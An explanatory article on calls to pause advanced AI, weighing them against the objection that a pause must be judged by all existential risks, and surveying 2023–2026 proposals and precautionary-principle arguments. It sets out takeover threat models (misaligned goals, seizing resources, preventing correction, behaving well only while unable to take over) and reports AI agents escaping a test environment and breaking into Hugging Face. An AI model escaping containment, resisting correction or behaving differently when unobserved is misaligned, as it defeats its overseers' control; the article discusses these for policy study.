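# Pausing advanced AI as a precaution, and the objection that a pause must be judged by all existential risks

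## What the dispute is about

A pause on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition, such as providing strong evidence that the systems are safe. A pause imposed by law or treaty is usually called a moratorium. Campaigners and some researchers have called for a pause since at least 2023, and the heads of leading AI companies joined them in September 2026. They fear that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future.

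Many critics of a pause accept that this danger may be real. They object that humanity also faces war, engineered pandemics and risks from other technologies, and that a pause would change those risks too, perhaps for the worse. So a pause could make AI safer and still leave humanity less likely to survive. The total-risk objection is that a pause should be judged by its effect on the chance of catastrophe from any cause.

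### The danger and the technology

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a collapse or lock-in that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk* of threats of "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of lasting ruin to its potential. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described two cases other than extinction. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime rules the whole planet and nobody can escape it. Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited* that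 Covid was not an existential risk, even though he puts its death toll at more than 25 million.

Total existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over a stated period. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term similarly, for the probability that accumulates over time. The period matters because a risk that is tiny over ten years can be very large over a thousand.

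Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Narrow AI does one kind of task; AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, includes military and economic ability in its definition, and expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI is as general as a human mind. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and no harmful aims of its own.

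### Why superintelligence might be catastrophic

Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and Ord told Fitch that humans owe this position to their mental abilities, not their physical ones. If machines surpass people in those abilities, it's not obvious how people would stay in charge. Such machines wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since a very capable system might do just what its owners want, but its capability doesn't ensure that it will. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Making a system smarter would then help it reach its goal without improving the goal itself.

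Developers also don't know how to give an AI system a chosen goal. They run a training process that adjusts a large neural network until its behaviour scores well, but they have no dependable way to check which aims, if any, the system has acquired. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, but people didn't end up with that as their goal. Instead, they developed tastes, such as a liking for sugar and fat, that tracked good nutrition until junk food appeared. A trained AI system could likewise acquire a substitute for the intended goal that produces the right behaviour in training but quite different behaviour outside it.

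The last part of the argument is about what a capable system would do with a wrong goal. Energy, money, influence and staying switched on help with nearly every goal, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility. A superintelligence with a long-range goal that nobody intended would have a similar reason to take resources that people need to live, and to stop anyone from correcting it. Testing may not reveal the problem in time, because good behaviour from a system that has no chance of taking over is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe.

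People disagree about how much weight this danger deserves, and estimates of it run from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as treating loss of control as a hypothesised risk. Ord has noted that the evidence has changed in one respect. The classic argument was about systems like the game-playing programs of the 2010s, which learned to win but had no information about human values. Language models are trained on a vast body of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and they are not by nature agents that pursue goals. Ord thinks the difficulty is now "making them care" about ethics, rather than informing them about it. He also expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, and developers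 have since done so, which makes the change less reassuring.

### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk, the danger of being in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, the danger of moving into a new condition. Ord's *The Precipice* adopted the distinction but renamed step risk "transition risk", as Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

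The risk from asteroids and nuclear war builds up over time. In the example from the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen. Background risk is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. If that chance were the same every year, say *h*, humanity's chance of getting through *n* years without one would be (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At an invented figure of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 per cent over ten years, 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

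If the world is already dangerous, standing still isn't safe in the long run. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If that century were repeated enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

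Transition risk, by contrast, is the one-off chance of catastrophe when a dangerous technology, such as superintelligence, first arrives. Waiting another year does not by itself add to it. The risk depends on the condition of the technology and of the world at that moment, so a delay reduces it if people use the time to prepare, but not otherwise. McAleese describes a sudden jump in total risk when superintelligence arrives, after which the total stops rising because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence protects humanity from all other dangers. The second outcome is a large assumption, since it requires that the system be able to remove those dangers and that whoever controls it let it do so.

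Background risk is existential risk from causes other than superintelligence. It includes risk from synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which may bring transitions of their own, so it can jump from one decade to the next. McAleese thinks the best argument for hurrying AI rests on these new technologies, because asteroids and nuclear war add little risk by comparison. Ord also identifies risk factors, events that may not end humanity's prospects themselves but make an existential catastrophe more likely. His leading example is war between great powers. He told Fitch that ruling it out might remove a tenth of the coming century's existential risk, so a pause's effect on relations between rival states matters even if no war would kill everyone.

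### How lowering one risk can raise the total

Suppose danger A has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's prospects this century, and danger B a 1 per cent chance. A government adopts a policy that cuts A to 8 per cent but raises B to 4 per cent. The total risk rises from about 11 per cent to about 12 per cent, but anyone who looks only at A will call the policy a success because that risk has fallen by a fifth.

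If the two dangers are independent, the chance of escaping both is the product of the chances of escaping each. Without the policy, that chance is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, which leaves a total risk of 10.9 per cent. With the policy, it is 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.883, and the total risk is 11.7 per cent, so the policy makes catastrophe more likely. If B had risen only to 2 per cent, the total risk would have fallen to 9.8 per cent and the policy would have been worth having. The policy breaks even when B is a little above 3 per cent.

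The figures are made up and show only that such an outcome is possible. If A is the risk from superintelligence and B is all other existential risk, it is an open question whether a pause would raise B at all, and it might lower it. Ord worries that language models make it easier for malicious people to engineer pathogens. If he is right, halting work on more capable models would limit that danger too.

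### The two positions

Supporters of a pause hold that nobody should build superintelligence before there is good reason to think people will survive it. Extinction is final, whereas a delay only postpones the benefits, at least for humanity as a whole. MIRI asks for a halt until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely, which it believes could take several generations of researchers. Supporters need not think AI is the only danger. MIRI quotes a statement, signed by many senior AI researchers, that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters who accept that a pause must be judged by all existential risks can argue that the transition to superintelligence is so dangerous, and the background risk each year so small, that a halt would also lower the total risk. Bostrom once leaned this way. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence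 27*, his 2014 book judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI.

Critics answer that pausing is risky too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", and compares it to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who may die from an operation or from waiting. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) had already warned of "the pitfalls of considering superintelligence risk in isolation". It argued that while dangerous biotechnology remains unchecked, one capable fanatic could end humanity without any help from a superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper, argue that technological progress can also reduce risk by speeding up technical remedies and making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Critics can accept these arguments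 and still support some delay. In Bostrom's own models, a brief pause shortly before full deployment is often best, and McAleese concludes that delay lowers total risk if AI is dangerous enough relative to other risks.

Both camps can accept the arithmetic of A and B, then, and still disagree about what to do. Four questions divide them.

How much a pause would reduce the risk from AI depends on whether the extra time makes AI safer. Alignment researchers might use the time well, or they might learn little without access to more capable systems. How much other existential risks count against a pause depends on how large they are and how much advanced AI would reduce them. If they are tiny, even a long pause would add little danger from them, but if some new weapon is a few years off, a pause could make human survival much less likely.

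A pause might also cause harm. For example, enforcing it could concentrate power, or unused computing power could accumulate (a "compute overhang") and let AI advance abruptly once the pause ended.

The remaining question is whose lives count, which can't be settled by estimating risk. On an impersonal view, possible future people matter as well as those alive now, so extinction is far worse than any delay. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who holds it must weigh the benefit of a safer, later transition against the people who will die of age and disease while waiting for medicine that superintelligence might bring. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, so his case for moving fairly soon does not simply reverse his 2014 judgement. On the person-affecting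 view, total existential risk is only part of what matters, and a policy that lowers it could still leave people now living worse off.

### Why the dispute became urgent in 2026

For years the dispute was about machines that nobody knew how to build. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems work for long stretches on their own and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading companies AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, which may matter most for the timing of a pause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress decades of progress into years or months. A government that waits for clearer signs of danger might then have very little time to act on them.

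On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Within days the heads of leading laboratories had jointly called for a pause and warned that the technology could slip beyond human control, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). World leaders discussed the race to superintelligence at the United Nations later that month. In a statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions. In October the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important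 Questions* (2026).

By November the head of Meta was saying that superintelligence "is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). The same month Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used a public panel to call for a pause in frontier training (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur on the same panel, described a training ban as "an exhaustive surveillance state".

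## What has been proposed, from a slower pace to an international ban

In the mildest of these proposals, an AI company keeps each new model out of its own research for two weeks. In the strictest, governments ban large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades. Journalists and campaigners call much of the range in between a "pause", so it matters what each proposal would stop, who would have to stop it, for how long, and what would end the pause.

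The length of a pause matters especially for the total-risk objection. With the same invented background risk as before, 0.1 per cent a year, the total would be about 0.2 per cent over a two-year delay and about 3 per cent over a thirty-year ban.

### Six months, or no end date

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Existing systems could keep running, and other AI research could continue. No leading lab paused its training, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded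 an AI company that year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter, arguing in TIME that it understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought six months was far too short for a problem that could take thirty years or more to solve. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also track the chips sold and, as a last resort, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

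### Building an off switch

A worldwide moratorium would require the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand, which doesn't yet exist. In May 2025, two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments build this capacity, which they call an "Off Switch", before they agree on whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want it, since it would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

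Barnett and Scher themselves want governments to use the switch. Their "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without risking catastrophe. They think that could take decades of research.

They compare the Halt with three other futures. In the first, the US government races for control of AI; in the second, private companies carry on with little regulation; and in the third, rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They rate each future on loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in (a bad regime or set of values becoming permanent). They rate the Halt "low" on everything except lock-in, which they rate "mid", and the American project "high" on everything except misuse. The comparison covers several dangers, but only ones that AI creates or worsens. The ratings are their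 own judgements, without probabilities, and they concede that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

In October 2025 the call for a ban reached a much wider public, when tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories left open the practical details, including how to enforce the prohibition. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a government would have to ban something it could measure instead.

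### The MIRI draft agreement

The following month, a MIRI team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a draft treaty that does this. The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to eventually include nearly every country, and would be the first members of its executive council. Because neither trusts the other, each could also check compliance independently.

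**Training.** Members would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that were near the frontier but not at it, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they expect negotiators to revise it.

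**Chips.** Governments can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. This is easier because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Members would track new chips as factories made them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need physical access, because tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip itself is still at an early stage.

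By a rough calculation, the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could break the rule on approvals fairly easily but would find the outright ban much harder to break. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

**Research.** That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and the sixteen chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. Eventually consumer computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer,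 the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. A different approach to AI might need so little computing that the chip limits would be useless.

For these reasons, members would also prohibit research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They would still allow narrow AI, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they see no way to stop progress by limiting computing power alone.

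**Verification and enforcement.** The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden work. Coalition members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the coalition. If that failed, they would impose sanctions and then turn to unspecified "other means" of disrupting a project, which Yudkowsky described more bluntly.

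**Length and end.** The agreement has no fixed term. Scher and colleagues expect that it might have to last for decades. They say a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest several conditions for lifting the pause, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. The agreement might also collapse first. Leaders who suspected a secret project somewhere would have to weigh the danger that it would succeed against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

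The team admits that the political will for all this is missing, and offers a version in stages that starts with transparency between governments. They designed the scheme for a world in which nobody had yet trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. Once such systems exist, they write, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, so delay could make the scheme more intrusive. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the 2025 draft may be too weak by the team's own standard.

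### Slowing down without stopping

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In July staff of several companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Their proposal is close to the Off Switch but does not include a plan to use it.

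In August OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. This came after its AI agents escaped their intended environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Yicai that the suspension covered the newest models meant for release and lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when other work resumed. Even so, the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

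Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared a few days later. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that they have time to make each one safe and outsiders have time to confirm it. BNN Bloomberg described what the company heads wanted as a pause, but Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which makes him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to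 teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan starts with the companies, which would each give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify. The steps can overlap. Competition law is an obstacle to the agreement between companies, as Felstead had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government help.

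Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the call on social media. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Their endorsement did not commit them to carrying out each of Amodei's steps.

On 30 November Amodei followed with a proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much more capable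 model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the delay as a proactive step to improve security and alignment. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

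Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used their own model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), they estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a company can stop one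 activity for weeks and delay its overall progress by much less.

### The renewed calls for a halt

Lifland's group welcomes the waiting periods but wants a real pause. It would have the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

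By early October more than 60 civil society organisations and experts had called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The demand had spread well beyond AI safety researchers. One signatory was Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that joined with other members of the free-expression network IFEX (*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). A moratorium on frontier AI is broader than the prohibition of October 2025 because it applies to the most capable current systems, whether or not they are close to superintelligence. In November Dan Hendrycks also called for a pause in frontier training.

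The Future of Life Institute's proposals are now narrower than its 2023 letter in one respect and more demanding in others. In September Aguirre asked every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Under his proposal, other development could continue under licence if companies could guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems were safe and controllable. Executives could face criminal charges if a system did serious harm.

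### How governments have responded

Governments have mostly asked for control rather than a halt. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

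At the United Nations that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and fuller disclosure of incidents, but again not for a halt. Amodei told the UN that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as AsiaOne reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

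President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That is a serious obstacle to the MIRI draft, which depends on American leadership. His administration has taken smaller steps, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, includes measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how much AI anyone may train.

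### The terms compared

Most of the stricter proposals end on a condition instead of a date, so nobody can know in advance how long they would last.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must act | How long, or until when | Halt or slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | Temporary halt |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large new training runs | Everyone, including armies | Indefinitely | Halt |
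| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Development and deployment of frontier AI | All countries | Until there is justified confidence in safety, possibly decades | Halt |
| Public statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Halt to superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | A US-Chinese coalition, then all countries | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Halt, with existing and narrow AI exempt |
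| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright | Companies first, then governments | He hopes to gain a year or two | Slower pace |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, such as recursive self-improvement | All countries | No fixed term | Partial halt |
| Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, September 2026 | Nothing outright | Governments and AI companies | No fixed term | Testing and oversight |
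| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much more capable new model to improve later ones | Frontier AI companies | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer if an agency decides | Slower pace |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | The United States first, then other countries by agreement | Many years, unless talks with China fail | Halt, then a long slowdown |

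## The case for caution when the loss cannot be undone

Anyone who asks for a halt with no end date is asking the world to give up something valuable because of a danger that nobody has proved. Advocates think this is reasonable, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control from humanity for good.
2. The chance of this is not negligible.
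3. Nobody can yet measure the chance well.
4. A delay is reversible. If it turns out to have been unnecessary, people can start developing AI again.
5. So, until people understand the danger better, it is better to wait too long than to go ahead too soon.

The case for caution rests mostly on the loss being permanent. People usually learn to handle a new technology by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, argue that the first uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, mass unemployment or an AI-powered police state, but not a takeover by AI systems.

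*Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by an engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026), favours watching closely and stepping in quickly once there is evidence of harm, rather than regulating for speculative harms. That is good advice for most technologies, and it could work for AI too if small accidents come before large ones. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably one such small accident. But the policy fails if we cannot recover from the first serious accident.

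Advocates of a pause mostly rely on expert opinion to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The same year Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Scher and colleagues call even 10 per cent "unacceptable", and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The experts' figures are judgements and answer slightly different questions, but the argument doesn't depend on an exact number.

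In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI calls the risk of delaying too long real but "far smaller than the risk of undershooting". A reader commented more bluntly, "If we overshoot, we have a thousand years to correct that." Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt industry, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course poses a greater risk of such rule. A delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it, even if humanity as a whole can reverse it.

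### The precautionary principle

A person could accept that the loss would be permanent and the odds unknown, and still prefer to take the chance, so advocates of a pause also need a rule for choosing when the odds are unknown. The precautionary principle is a family of such rules, which call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to past mistakes. For example, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos until scientists had proved that it caused lung disease, when it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

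The best-known weak version comes from a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. The scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at the Wingspread conference in 1998 argued for a stronger version, in which people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

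The weak version settles little about AI, because hardly anyone in the dispute thinks developers should wait for proof of danger before taking precautions. A company that tests its models and hires alignment researchers already complies. The strong version could support a pause, because it would require AI companies to show that their systems were safe before building them. It leaves open how good the evidence would have to be, though it isn't usually taken to require absolute certainty.

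In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel reports that critics call weak versions of the principle true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They call strong versions incoherent, because precautions can also do harm, and the principle then forbids the steps it requires. Some defenders would apply the principle only to threats that meet a minimum standard of evidence. Steel answers that this doesn't help when the harm from the precaution meets the same standard.

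### Versions for catastrophes only

Another answer to the objection is to apply the precautionary principle only to the worst cases. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar best known for arguing that precaution forbids every option, defended a version of this approach. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm from a risk. He adds that politicians have reason to delay when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. His third reason is that a danger with known odds differs from one whose odds nobody knows.

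Philosophers have often built such a principle from the maximin rule, under which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if there's a 99 per cent chance that the second would yield 15.

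In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. People pay a modest premium because they care much less about keeping that money than about keeping their home.

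Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, because extinction is unacceptable. It probably also meets the condition about realistic threats, because there is a plausible account of how the catastrophe could happen, and many of the people who know the technology best take it seriously.

Advocates have more trouble with the question of whether anyone can give reliable probabilities. Expert estimates differ so widely that probably nobody can, but in that case advocates shouldn't treat the 10 per cent figure as known. If they did know it, they could weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way, without maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for attending to the worst case: a dislike of unknown odds, and the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. It argues that the second is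 the better basis for precaution. Someone who accepts this can believe that the risk is exactly 10 per cent and still be more cautious than a simple average of outcomes would suggest.

People disagree most about the gains they would forgo. The economist Jonathan Aldred proposed reading Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can make up for them. That is plausible for extinction. A world with cheap energy and no cancer is worth a lot, but most people wouldn't accept a sizeable chance of killing everyone to get it a decade earlier. But Reece (2026) quotes, with reservations, an issue of the newsletter Stratechery whose author would rather "roll the dice" than live under global regulation of intelligence: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." This objection is less about losing the gains from AI than about what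 it would take to enforce a ban.

The bigger difficulty is that the cautious option has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a pause can't do that. A secret project might build superintelligence anyway, or a war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity in the meantime. Since extinction is possible with or without a pause, the worst outcome is the same and maximin yields a tie. The rule ignores how likely the worst outcomes are, so a pause would not rank higher for making extinction less likely. Steel also objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Everyone agrees that people should accept guaranteed protection from catastrophe if they give up almost nothing for it, but real decisions about the environment are seldom like that, and neither is the decision whether to pause AI.

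Two other versions leave more room for judgement. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's principle for catastrophic harm has eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people need to know about the threat and what makes a precaution appropriate. Under her framework, decision-makers would also estimate the likelihood of harm in different scenarios, look for every available precaution, judge how effective each would be and name who is responsible for carrying it out. For AI, the catastrophe is easy to identify, but it is harder to judge whether a precaution would work and decide who should carry it out. Proposals vary a good deal on these two points. The MIRI draft treaty specifies the countries, inspectors and thresholds, whereas the 2023 open letter asked all the labs to stop and left most other details open.

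Steel's own version is a template: if there is a certain level of evidence for a certain harm, take a certain precaution. The precaution must be consistent, which means that the same rule, once filled in, must not also count against it. It should also be efficient, which means the least costly of the consistent precautions.

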